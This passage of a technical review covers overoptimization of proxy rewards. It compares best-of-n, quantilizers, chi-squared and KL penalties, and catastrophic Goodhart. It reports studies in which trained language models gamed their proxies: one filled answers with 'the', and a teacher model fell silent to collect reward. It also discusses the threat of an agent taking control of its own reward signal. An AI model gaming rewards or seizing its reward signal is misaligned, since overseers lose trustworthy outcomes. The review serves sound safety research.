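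The second test reused the gold reward model and responses of Coste and colleagues, with small proxies trained on up to 80,000 comparisons. Where the gold reward rose and then fell, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature stayed at the peak. Where the proxy conflicted with the gold reward from the start, the unchanged base policy did best. These results appear as plots, with no number given for the reward recovered.

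In both tests, the gain from adding a temperature is mostly relative to best-of-n with too many samples. Choosing a smaller n also avoids the decline and takes less compute. This is the selection-time version of early stopping, and HedgeTune can also find the best n for ordinary best-of-n. The tests don't establish how much the temperature adds beyond that.

#### A test on harmful answers

Aminian and colleagues compared upper limits on the loss that ordinary and soft best-of-n can incur from using an imperfect proxy. When n is very large, the limit for ordinary best-of-n depends on the proxy's largest error on any output. The limit for the soft version depends on an average that gives extra weight to large errors, plus a term for selecting less strongly. The soft version therefore has the smaller limit when the largest errors are much larger than typical ones, and ordinary best-of-n has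 the smaller limit when the proxy is perfect. A smaller limit doesn't guarantee a smaller loss, so an experiment is needed to compare how well the two methods perform.

The experiment used Olmo-2 1B, a small open language model, and a dataset of prompts for finding safety failures. The two proxies were a strong reward model and a weaker one, and GPT-4o supplied the true reward by scoring each answer's harmlessness from 0 to 2. With the weak proxy, harmlessness fell at large n, and softer selection reduced the fall. The results appear only as plots. The GPT-4o prompt defines the scores as 0, 1 and 2 but then gives the answer options as "1, 2, or 3", which may have added errors to the scores.

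### Keeping the cap fixed while n grows

In ordinary best-of-n, n sets both how many outputs there are to choose from and how far the policy can move from the base policy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses the trade-off this creates. A larger n makes a good output more likely to appear among the samples, but it also increases how wrong the proxy can be about the selected output.

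The second effect is the quantilizer's guarantee applied to the proxy's error instead of to harm. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it is under the base policy, so the average squared error can grow at most n-fold, and the typical error at most √n-fold. If the proxy's typical error is 0.1 on the base policy's outputs, it could reach 0.4 on best-of-16 outputs and 1 on best-of-100 outputs. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows at about this rate.

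Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, applies at selection time the kind of chi-squared penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues tested in simulators. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw n outputs and find a threshold for the proxy reward. Outputs below it get a weight of zero, and the weight of the others rises in a straight line with their proxy reward. The threshold is set so that the weights average 1.
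2. Go through the outputs and accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.
3. Return the first accepted output.

The weights work like a quantilizer's, except that they rise gradually above the threshold. The largest weight is roughly the range of the proxy reward divided by the penalty coefficient, so it no longer depends on n, the number of samples drawn. If the coefficient is a tenth of the range, no output becomes more than about 10 times as likely. An ordinary KL-regularized policy with the same coefficient could make a rare, top-scoring output up to 22,000 times as likely.

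Huang and colleagues tested this on school mathematics (GSM8K), exam questions in mathematics and chemistry (MMLU) and harder mathematics problems (MATH). The true reward was whether the answer was correct. The table shows the percentage lift in accuracy over the base policy, the small model Phi-3-Mini, for four reward models in order of size. In each cell, best-of-8,192 comes first and InferenceTimePessimism second.

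| Task | 1.4B reward model | 2B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −5.6 / +0.9 | +4.1 / +5.6 | +12.1 / +12.0 | +13.1 / +12.4 |
| MMLU | −5.6 / −0.7 | +7.6 / +14.3 | +25.4 / +24.5 | +16.2 / +21.1 |
| MATH | +3.3 / +3.4 | +15.4 / +18.4 | +41.7 / +41.5 | +21.7 / +26.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism had the higher average in 8 of the 12 cases. The difference was clearest on GSM8K with the smallest reward model, where best-of-8,192 did worse than the base policy and InferenceTimePessimism did not. The uncertainty is about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points on the other tasks, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that many of the differences are not statistically significant. They suspect that right-or-wrong tasks suit ordinary best-of-n, because their theory predicts near-optimal results on such tasks when n is well chosen.

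The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, since it uses that method's best penalty coefficient but a fixed, very large n for best-of-n. In the experiments that varied n, Huang and colleagues used ordinary best-of-n whenever InferenceTimePessimism accepted none of the outputs, so the fixed cap did not apply to those answers.

### What limits the safeguard

Best-of-n takes a lot of compute, because a cap of 1,000 requires generating 1,000 outputs for every answer, while a model trained by reinforcement learning generates only one. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling* analyses a simplified case, in which the reward of a long output is the average of its parts' rewards, and finds that selecting among whole outputs becomes inefficient as they get longer. Selecting part by part avoids this inefficiency but weakens the overall cap, because the caps on the parts multiply. MIRI acknowledged the same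 problem with quantilizers in repeated games.

*BoNBoN Alignment* proposes training a model to imitate the outputs of best-of-n, so that each answer needs only one draw. Such a model may lose the cap, which holds for best-of-n because every output comes straight from the base policy. The trained model only approximates the best-of-n distribution and can raise the probability of some outputs by more than a factor of n. Carey's cloned quantilizers lost their guarantee in a similar way. Developers could partly check for this by computing the probability of an output under the trained and base models and seeing whether the ratio exceeds n, but the check covers only the outputs they examine.

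Best-of-n sampling can make an output at most n times as likely as it is under the base policy. As with a quantilizer, this cap protects against bad outputs only if the base policy rarely produces them. If a top-scoring hack appears once in 10,000 base outputs, it will appear in about 0.16% of answers under best-of-16 and 9.5% under best-of-1,000. A base policy already trained on a flawed proxy may produce such hacks much more often than a model trained only to imitate people.

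This suggests a simple rule for choosing a safe n. If a harmful output occurs at rate p under the base policy and the designer can accept a rate of at most h, any n up to h/p is safe. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a limit of 1 in 500, n can be as high as 20. The rule requires an estimate of p but doesn't require judging the selected outputs, and it holds even if the proxy always ranks the harmful output first.

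None of these studies chose n by limiting how often a harmful output could appear. Gao and colleagues tracked the average gold reward, Huang and colleagues measured accuracy, and Khalaf and colleagues designed HedgeTune to maximize the average true reward. Aminian and colleagues came closest, because their true reward was harmlessness, but they too reported averages. HedgeTune's calibration data would allow choosing n this way if the true reward were 1 for a harmful output and 0 for any other. The same reweighting would then estimate the rate of harm at every n.

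## Can KL divergence compare optimization strength across methods?

KL divergence can compare different settings of one method and roughly compare methods that only reweight samples from the base policy. It can't fairly compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling. It also predicts rare hacks poorly, because two policies with the same KL divergence can differ by a factor of thousands in how likely they are to produce one.

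### Why researchers use it

Researchers can calculate or estimate any soft optimizer's KL divergence from its base policy without knowing the true reward. For quantilizers and best-of-n, the formulas in the previous section usually suffice. For a trained language model, researchers sample outputs from it, take the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under the model and under the base policy, and average the results. In *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) write that researchers customarily compare methods by plotting reward or win rate against KL divergence. They treat a small divergence as a sign that the model has kept the abilities of its base policy.

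KL divergence works well as a scale within one method, as Gao and colleagues showed by fitting separate curves to reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Developers also track it during training. A very large value can be a sign of a bug or a broken model, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

KL divergence also works fairly well for comparing methods that reweight the same samples. Such methods change an output's probability only according to its proxy reward, so all of the divergence comes from selecting on the proxy. Best-of-n gets nearly the best result possible for its KL divergence. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* shows that its win rate over the base policy is less than one percentage point below the optimum. In the robot planner that Bakshi and Bose tested, exponential and chi-squared weights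 on the same 256 plans gave similar true rewards at equal KL divergence, but the match was rough. A curve fitted to the exponential results predicted the chi-squared results to within 16% to 57% of their spread, depending on the task.

### Why reinforcement learning doesn't fit the scale

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain in gold reward, and more before overoptimization began. Best-of-n searches close to the base policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy from the previous step, so the changes accumulate. At equal KL divergence, reinforcement learning therefore looks like the gentler optimizer, although it may have optimized the proxy reward just as hard.

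Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two rewards but peaked at a higher gold reward. Gao and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across algorithms.

KL divergence can include policy changes that are unrelated to the reward. Suppose a model learns to open every answer with a phrase that the base policy uses once in 1,000 answers, but otherwise answers as before. If neither the proxy reward nor the true reward depends on the phrase, both stay the same. Yet the model's KL divergence from the base policy is 6.9 nats, more than the 5.9 nats of best-of-1,000 sampling.

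The other reason is that a policy with a small KL divergence from the base policy can still behave very differently, depending on which answers become more likely. Suppose a program checks answers, and the base policy gives 40% correct answers, 10% hacks that the checker accepts, and 50% answers that it rejects. A policy that always answers correctly and a policy that hacks 66% of the time can both have a KL divergence of 0.92 nats from the base policy. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a KL penalty limits how far a policy moves but not the direction, and that the probability of hacking can change by at most √(KL/2), which at 1 nat is 71 percentage points.

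### What one nat allows

That limit is loose for rare events, but an exact calculation gives a tighter one. A quantilizer with q = 1/e samples from the top 37% of the base policy's outputs and makes each of them e (about 2.72) times as likely. The natural logarithm of e is 1, so the KL divergence is exactly 1 nat. An event with a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy can rise to at most 2.72 in a million. Best-of-6 has almost the same KL divergence, 0.96 nats, but can make an event up to six times as likely.

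Now consider a policy whose only constraint is a KL budget of 1 nat. The cheapest way to raise an event's probability from p to P is to multiply every output in the event by one factor and every other output by another. The divergence is then:

KL = P · log(P/p) + (1 − P) · log((1 − P)/(1 − p))

With p at one in a million and P at 9.5%, the first term is 0.095 × log(95,000), or 1.09. The second is 0.905 × log(0.905), or −0.09. They add up to 1.00, so the event can happen about 9.5% of the time within the budget. That is roughly 35,000 times the quantilizer's limit at the same KL divergence.

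The budget allows such a large increase because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. An event that becomes 95,000 times likelier contributes only 11.5 nats when it happens, and it happens in fewer than a tenth of the outputs. Making the event rarer in the base policy does little to limit this increase. If its probability starts at one in a billion, 1 nat can still raise it to 5.9%.

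A policy with a 1-nat budget need not behave this way. But if the rare event had the highest proxy reward and all other outcomes had equal proxy reward, the policy that maximizes proxy reward within the budget would behave exactly this way. An optimizer that has found a rare, high-scoring hack is close to that situation.

### Why reported values are hard to compare

Even for a single method, the number of nats depends on what the researchers measured.

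Some papers report KL divergence per response or per conversation, and others report it per token. In the 2020 summarization study, the summaries with a divergence of 250 nats had about 5 nats per token. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, tested whether the per-token figure tracks behaviour. They trained a language model to play a teacher in a chat, with a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, and it learned to send empty replies. When they lengthened the chat without raising the budget, the divergence per token fell, but empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The model used much of its budget early to switch to silence, and staying silent then added little divergence. Cohen and colleagues recommend considering the total divergence.

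In control tasks, the same problem arises with steps and episodes. Bakshi and Bose's figures are for a single planning decision, and their robot arm makes 150 decisions in a run. In the earlier example of the robot and the one-way door, 0.018 nats per step added up to 1.8 nats over 100 steps. Averaging over prompts can also hide large divergences, since an average of 1 nat could mean 100 nats on one prompt in a hundred and none on the rest. Cohen and colleagues avoid this in their theory by using the largest divergence over everything the agent might observe.

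The direction of the divergence also matters. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) illustrates this with demonstrators who avoid a tree by steering left half the time and right half the time. If the demonstrators come first in the KL term, a learner that always steers safely to one side gets an infinite penalty, while one that sometimes hits the tree gets a small one. If the learner comes first, the penalties are reversed. PPO limits each update by comparing a recent version of the policy, which comes first, with the new one, so it doesn't bound the divergence from the base policy that Gao and colleagues plotted.

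Researchers also choose different base policies. Gao and colleagues measured KL divergence from a model fine-tuned on human demonstrations, while Cohen and colleagues used a model trained only to predict text. The text predictor may already produce many outputs that the fine-tuned model rarely would, so the same final policy could have a small divergence from one and a large divergence from the other.

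Neither figure measures how far the policy is from the people the model imitates. Cohen and colleagues give a short proof that small KL divergences of the people and the policy from the model do not guarantee a small divergence of the policy from the people. Suppose people never take some action, a model trained to imitate them takes it 1% of the time, and the final policy is identical to that model. The people's divergence from the model is only 0.01 nats and the policy's divergence from the model is zero, but the policy's divergence from the people is infinite. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) instead bounds the imitator's divergence from the demonstrator directly, over the imitator's whole lifetime, so an event that is extremely unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator.

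Estimating KL divergence adds more error. Beirami and colleagues show that the usual formula for best-of-n can overstate the divergence. If the base policy has two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100 and keeps growing with n. For long texts the error is usually tiny. If no output has a probability above one in a million, the error is at most 0.02 nats at n = 100. An overestimate for best-of-n can't explain Gao and colleagues' result, because correcting it would widen the gap between best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

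For trained models, researchers have to estimate the divergence from a limited sample of outputs. *BoNBoN Alignment* warns that this can be very difficult, and that a policy trained against the estimate may learn to exploit its errors. In its experiments, response length varied widely between models in ways that the estimated KL divergence did not reflect.

### Other measures

The quantilizer with q = 1/e can also be measured on several other scales. The table treats its value on each scale as a limit and shows the highest probability that any policy within that limit could give to an event, depending on how rare the event is under the base policy.

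| Limit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio of 2.72 | 0.27% | 0.00027% | 0.00000027% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 1.72 | 4.2% | 0.13% | 0.004% |
| KL divergence of 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| Total variation distance of 0.63 | 63% | 63% | 63% |

Total variation distance, the largest difference between two policies in the probability of any event, is the worst of the four measures for safety. Cohen and colleagues prove that when a policy maximizes the proxy reward under a limit on this distance, only the actions that are best for the proxy become more likely, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. A limit on KL divergence at least prevents events that have zero probability under the base policy.

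#### Density ratio and chi-squared divergence

The density-ratio cap gives the strictest protection, and for quantilizers and best-of-n the designer knows it in advance. Reinforcement learning has no such cap, and Gao and colleagues report none for their trained policies. A researcher can compute the ratio for sampled outputs, but the largest ratio may belong to an output that was never sampled. The cap is also a crude measure of how much a policy has changed overall, because a single output that becomes 1,000 times likelier can set it at 1,000 even if the other outputs barely change.

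Chi-squared divergence lies between the two. It is calculated by dividing each output's probability under the optimized policy by its probability under the base policy, subtracting 1, squaring the result, and averaging over outputs drawn from the base policy. The policy that raised the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 9.5% and the quantilizer both have a KL divergence of 1 nat, but their chi-squared divergences are about 9,000 and 1.72.

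Bakshi and Bose prove that switching from one policy to another changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the first policy times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The chi-squared row of the table applies this bound to the probability of an event. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) has a looser version, which gives 0.16% instead of 0.13% for the one-in-a-million event.

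Bakshi and Bose could compute the chi-squared divergence exactly because their planner chooses among only 256 plans. For a language model, a few rare outputs can account for most of the divergence, so estimates from samples are unreliable. Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a separate network to estimate the divergence for their penalties.

#### Proxy reward

The proxy reward is easy to measure and is what the optimizer maximizes. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked more alike when compared by proxy reward than by KL divergence, though they cut the reinforcement-learning curves off at a proxy reward of 1.6 to keep the plot readable. To compare different reward models, they had to shift each model's scores so that the base policy averaged zero, and rescale the proxies against the gold model's preferences.

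Comparing methods at equal proxy reward instead of equal KL divergence can also change which one looks better. For example, Gao and colleagues' KL penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward at a given KL divergence. At equal proxy reward, a penalized run would therefore have a smaller KL divergence from the base policy than an unpenalized run, so its gold reward would be lower before the gold reward peaks and higher afterward.

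*iADD* (2026), a study of image generators, uses this kind of matching. It compares the diversity of each method's images at a fixed reward of 0.38, and their rewards at a fixed level of diversity. A KL-regularized baseline resisted reward hacking better but had a worse trade-off between reward and diversity than the paper's own method. Diversity is only one part of what a designer wants, so also measuring a separate true reward would make the comparison stronger.

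#### Win rate

A win rate over the base policy is how often a policy's output is judged better than one drawn from the base policy. It depends only on rankings, so the scale of the reward doesn't matter. A win rate judged by the proxy measures how hard the policy has optimized, while one judged by people or a gold model measures whether that optimization helped. *BoNBoN Alignment* and Beirami and colleagues report win rates over the base policy. The 2020 summarization study and Ackermann and colleagues compared outputs with fixed reference answers instead, so their win rates don't measure the distance from a base policy.

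The proxy's win rate becomes uninformative under strong optimization. It is 99.0% for best-of-100 and 99.9% for best-of-1,000, even though a rare hack can be ten times as frequent under best-of-1,000 as under best-of-100.

The ranking of methods can also depend on which win rate the researcher uses. *InfAlign* (2024) compares policies intended for best-of-n sampling, which draws several outputs and keeps the best. With one output per policy, a KL-regularized policy trained on percentiles has the highest win rate at a given KL divergence, and a model trained to imitate best-of-n comes close. With the best of two or four outputs, both do worse than policies trained on a reward that rises steeply near the top percentiles.

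A win rate also does not measure side effects, so *BoNBoN Alignment* plots it against average response length, which the training was not supposed to change. Other training methods changed length more to reach a win rate comparable to that of a model trained to imitate best-of-8. This kind of check needs neither a KL estimate nor a true reward, but the researcher has to guess in advance which unwanted changes to look for.

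## Why might KL regularization fail under strong fine-tuning?

KL regularization might fail because it limits how far a policy moves from the base policy, but not how wrong the proxy reward is about the outputs it moves toward. If the proxy reward has enormous errors on a few rare outputs, a policy can exploit them while staying almost identical to the base policy. The base policy also only imitates people, and it gives some probability to things people would never do. Researchers have proved that both problems can occur under idealized assumptions. Experiments have confirmed only parts of these arguments, mostly on small or older language models.

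### Rare outputs with enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split an output's proxy reward into two parts:

proxy reward = V + X

V is the true reward and X is the error. The argument depends on the tail of X, meaning how fast the probability that X exceeds t shrinks as t grows. X is heavy-tailed if this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Stock returns are a familiar example.

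Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². The base policy then makes an error above a million once in 10^12 outputs. Let a new policy raise that chance to 10/t, or one in 100,000, and otherwise copy the base policy. Its average error rises by at least 10, since it gains a million or more once in every 100,000 outputs. The KL divergence is:

KL ≈ 10⁻⁵ · log(10⁻⁵/10⁻¹²) − 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.00015 nats

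Rarer hacks require even less KL divergence. At t = 10^9, the same gain requires only about 0.0000002 nats. A gain of 1,000 instead of 10 would only require a larger t. With heavy-tailed error, therefore, for any proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches that reward within the limit.

None of this has to increase the true reward, V. If V is light-tailed, meaning the probability of very high values falls at least exponentially, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base policy can't have a much higher average V. Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

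A step in the proof by Aouad and colleagues of their scaling law shows why light tails protect. For a policy at KL divergence K from the base policy π₀, and any positive number s:

rise in average error ≤ (K + log E[exp(s·(X − μ))]) / s

The expectation is over the base policy's outputs, and μ is their average error. If the error is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best choice of s gives the σ√(2K) limit from the scaling law, so a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats can raise the average error by at most 0.017 standard deviations. If the error is heavy-tailed, the expectation is infinite for every s, and the inequality gives no limit.

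The argument also requires a policy that can reweight whole outputs freely. Language models can do this in ordinary RLHF, because writing a token adds it to the text and the reward depends only on the finished text. An agent in a random environment has less control over what happens, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

#### Whether training would find such a policy

The theorem shows that these policies exist, not that training reaches them. With an ordinary KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence both grow very large, so the true reward could grow too. They are more worried about designs that hold the KL divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019. A policy can raise its proxy reward by writing better answers, hacking more often or hacking more severely. They argue informally that more severe hacks need little extra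 KL divergence, and that once these hacks supply most of the reward, the policy loses little by letting its ordinary answers get worse.

Kwa and colleagues produced the failure on purpose by training a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters by PPO, adjusting the penalty to keep the KL divergence near a target of 0.5. A reward model supplied the true reward, and the proxy added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later it filled its answers with the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. They report sample outputs but no figures for the true reward, and they say that clipping the rewards would have prevented the failure. The run shows what heavy-tailed error can do to a KL-targeted policy, but not how common such error is.

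### When a weaker penalty does help

If the error X is light-tailed and independent of the true reward V, weakening the KL penalty raises the average true reward. The best KL-regularized policy multiplies each output's probability by exp((V + X)/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. This factor equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), and because V and X are independent, the second part has no effect on the distribution of V. The policy therefore selects for true reward as strongly as it would with a perfect proxy, and as β shrinks, the average true reward rises toward the highest value available. The argument holds for tails thinner than exponential, such as those of a normal distribution.

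Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for an agent that accepts any output whose proxy reward is above a threshold, which is effectively a quantilizer. As the threshold rises, the true reward grows without limit if the proxy's error is independent and light-tailed, but returns to the base policy's average if the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed.

They checked this by simulating best-of-n sampling with n up to 65,536, drawing the true reward V and the error X independently from chosen distributions. With normally distributed error, the true reward rose steadily with n. With moderately heavy-tailed error, it usually rose at first, then began to fall when n reached about 100 to 1,000. With error from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite average, selection never produced a real gain.

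The weak assumption is that the reward model's error is independent of the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to fail in practice. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall under heavy optimization, which shouldn't happen if the error is light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that outputs with large errors tend to have features that people dislike.

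The result can fail when independence is replaced with a milder assumption. In their counterexample, the true reward V has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so the proxy is unbiased at every level of true reward. An output can score 10 or more by being excellent (probability about 10^−23) or by being mediocre and overrated (about 4 in 10 million). Selecting for high scores therefore yields almost only mediocre outputs, whose true reward never exceeds 1 however high the threshold is.

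### Measured tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails: a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each. They also had Llama 2 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts and scored those with Starling.

The Pythia scores on random strings and the Starling scores on Llama's texts both looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the results on Llama's texts, since no developer would use random strings as a base policy.

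Sampling misses very rare outputs, so they also searched for high-scoring ones, using an existing method for finding strings that break a model's safety training. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its probability under Llama was about e^−1340. A policy that used it in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. In the heavy-tailed case, by contrast, a tiny divergence produces a large gain.

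These results are reassuring about typical outputs of those two models, but much less so about the extremes. A sample of 16,000 texts is too small to reveal what happens once in a million outputs, and the hacks in the worked case above happen once in 10^12. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and Kwa and colleagues say a stronger method might find heavier tails. They also measured the proxy reward rather than the error, though a light-tailed proxy with a heavy-tailed error would be unusual. A model with a limited input length has a finite number of possible inputs, so its scores can't strictly have a heavy tail. The practical question is whether they follow a heavy-tailed curve up to values large enough to matter.

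Both reward models are small and old by the standards of 2026. The gibberish attack by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, shows that newer models also overrate some rare outputs, but a high score alone does not make a distribution heavy-tailed.

### An imitator that cannot rule things out

Cohen and colleagues attribute the weakness to the base policy rather than the reward. They assume that the demonstrators are trustworthy and that the base policy predicts their behavior carefully. In a new situation, a careful predictor should be unsure what people would do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. A reinforcement learner with a KL budget can find those actions and make them common.

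Their proof uses an idealized predictor called Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. It gives a program that is b bits long an initial weight of 2^−b, so shorter programs count for more. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that imitates the demonstrators well, and add an instruction: after event E, do whatever maximizes the proxy reward.
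2. If the instruction takes Δ extra bits, the new program's initial weight is 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
3. If E has never happened, both programs have predicted the data equally well, so the ratio of their weights has not changed.
4. When E happens, the predictor therefore gives the reward-maximizing behaviour at least a 2^−Δ share of its probability. Switching to that behaviour costs a policy at most 0.69 · Δ nats, once, for the rest of its existence.

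If the instruction takes 1,000 bits, the KL limit is 693 nats. That is a lot for one answer, but it averages less than 0.001 nats per step for an agent that acts a million times. The agent can also imitate people until a suitable event occurs, saving its KL budget for when it stops imitating them.

More demonstrations barely help, because the amount of data does not appear in the limit. Extra data only makes simple events that have never happened harder to find. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions however much driving their developers record.

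The argument also assumes that near-maximal reward is dangerous and that the behaviour that earns it is simple to describe. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes control of its own reward signal.

#### The silent teacher

The earlier experiment in which a language model played a teacher and chats grew longer tested part of this. The base policy was Mixtral 8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text, and the same model played the student. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher's reward was the sum of these scores over a 256-token conversation. An empty reply scored 0.5. Empty messages use few tokens, so if the teacher and student both stayed silent, the teacher could collect that score many times in one conversation.

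With an ordinary per-token KL penalty, either the agent found a strategy that earned so much reward that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a limit on the total KL divergence over a conversation into the network, so that the agent could not exceed it. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward.

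GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the first policy in each pair.

| Pair | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base policy | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against base policy | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

More optimization made the teacher's behaviour worse and simpler, even within a hard budget. Cohen and colleagues add a rough argument that the budget, which limited divergence from a model of human teachers to 10 nats, did not keep the teacher that close to real ones. Since e^10 is about 22,000, a teacher who always stays silent is within 10 nats of human behaviour only if at least one human teacher in 22,000 would do the same. They find that implausible when the student is saying things like "I didn't want to bother you," so the divergence from real teachers was probably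 above 10 nats.

This supports the claim that reinforcement learning can turn an imitator toward simple behaviour that people rarely show. It does not test the claim that the most rewarding behaviour is simple because it is the most rewarding, since silence is simple for other reasons, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Mixtral is also not the ideal predictor that the theorem assumes, and the experiment covers one artificial task, one base model from before 2025 and an automated judge that is now old.

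### Objectives over very many outcomes

An agent that acts for weeks can bring about far more outcomes than anyone could score. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell such an agent for its proxy reward to be safe to maximize. They study objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent reached them, and give a minimum:

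bits needed ≥ D / a

a is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. If a is small, the designer has to score many acceptable outcomes, because most will be unreachable. D measures the gap between a safety threshold and the result of optimizing a goal unrelated to what the designer wants. It is the KL divergence between two coin flips, where the first coin's chance of heads is the threshold and the second's is the unrelated goal's average true reward plus half a standard deviation.

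The minimum depends heavily on these numbers. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.01 for the unrelated goal and a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any particular outcome, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. Ordinary preference datasets are larger than that. Marklund and colleagues suppose that pinning down one safe outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes, and that the designer would need millions or billions of them. Their pessimism therefore depends on acceptable outcomes being astronomically rare and on generalization being weak, since the theorem assumes that the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about another's. A second version allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups.

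A KL penalty helps in this model if it is strong enough. Marklund and colleagues show this in a theorem they call Goldilocks' Law, where an agent maximizes the proxy reward minus a penalty on its KL divergence from the best policies available without any knowledge of the environment. However few bits of information the designer can supply, some proxy and some penalty strength give more true reward than those starting policies, as long as policies that look equally good in advance actually differ. The theorem does not identify the right strength, and it doesn't cover every proxy. Neither this part of the argument nor the part about catastrophe includes experiments, so the link to fine-tuned language models remains theoretical.

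Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) have since revised their definition of catastrophe in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. Their baseline is the value that people would get with no agent deployed. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below this baseline, but the loss is too small to be a catastrophe. They therefore compare an agent's loss with the loss from a simple course of events that is unrelated to human preferences and in which the benefits of past human activity are gone. By this standard, the policies in Kwa and colleagues' theorem need not be catastrophic, because their true reward can stay near the base policy's. The outcome is much worse if the true reward has a heavy tail on the bad side. A hack that lowers the true reward by a million points once in 100,000 outputs lowers the average by 10, at the same KL divergence of 0.00015 nats.

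### Four replies

#### Bounded rewards

Clipping the proxy reward limits how much a rare hack can raise the average. If every score lies between −1 and 1, a hack that occurs once in 100,000 outputs can add at most 0.00002. The limit has to apply to each output, because if the designer instead caps the average proxy reward and keeps the KL penalty, rare hacks with enormous scores can still reach the cap with the least KL divergence.

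Kwa and colleagues note that clipping can create a new flaw in the proxy. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped profits has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Bounded rewards also don't prevent ordinary gaming. The silent teacher's reward was between 0 and 1 for each reply, and a KL budget of 1 nat can make a one-in-a-million hack common even when the reward is bounded.

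#### A chi-squared penalty

The chi-squared penalty described earlier is much larger than the KL penalty for rare hacks. Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³, which is still a heavy tail. Raising the probability of an error above 10⁶ to 10⁻⁵ produces a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 10⁸.

This leads to a guarantee. If σ is the standard deviation of the error under the base policy, the average error can rise by at most σ√χ², by the inequality that Bakshi and Bose used for their planner. That is never more than σ²/(4β) + β·χ², so for a policy that maximizes proxy reward minus β·χ²:

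true reward ≥ base policy's true reward − σ²/(4β)

With σ = 1 and β = 2.5, the policy can lose at most 0.1, whatever outputs it finds. This guarantee requires a finite σ, so it does not hold for the 1/t² tail of the first example, where σ is infinite, although the hack there still has a chi-squared divergence of about 100.

However, chi-squared divergence also grows quickly for harmless changes. If a policy changes each of 100 tokens slightly and independently, with a chi-squared divergence of 0.05 per token, the total chi-squared divergence is about 130, while the KL divergence is only about 2.5 nats. A penalty strong enough to block rare hacks may therefore also block useful changes to long answers. Huang and colleagues' selection method, described earlier, applies this kind of penalty when choosing among samples, so it needs no training.

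#### A pessimistic imitator

A chi-squared penalty still measures distance from the imitator, so it doesn't fix an imitator that mispredicts people. Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base policy to a pessimistic imitator, which keeps every model of the demonstrators that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If three plausible models put an action at 3%, 1% and 0%, the imitator puts it at 0%, and no policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can take that action.

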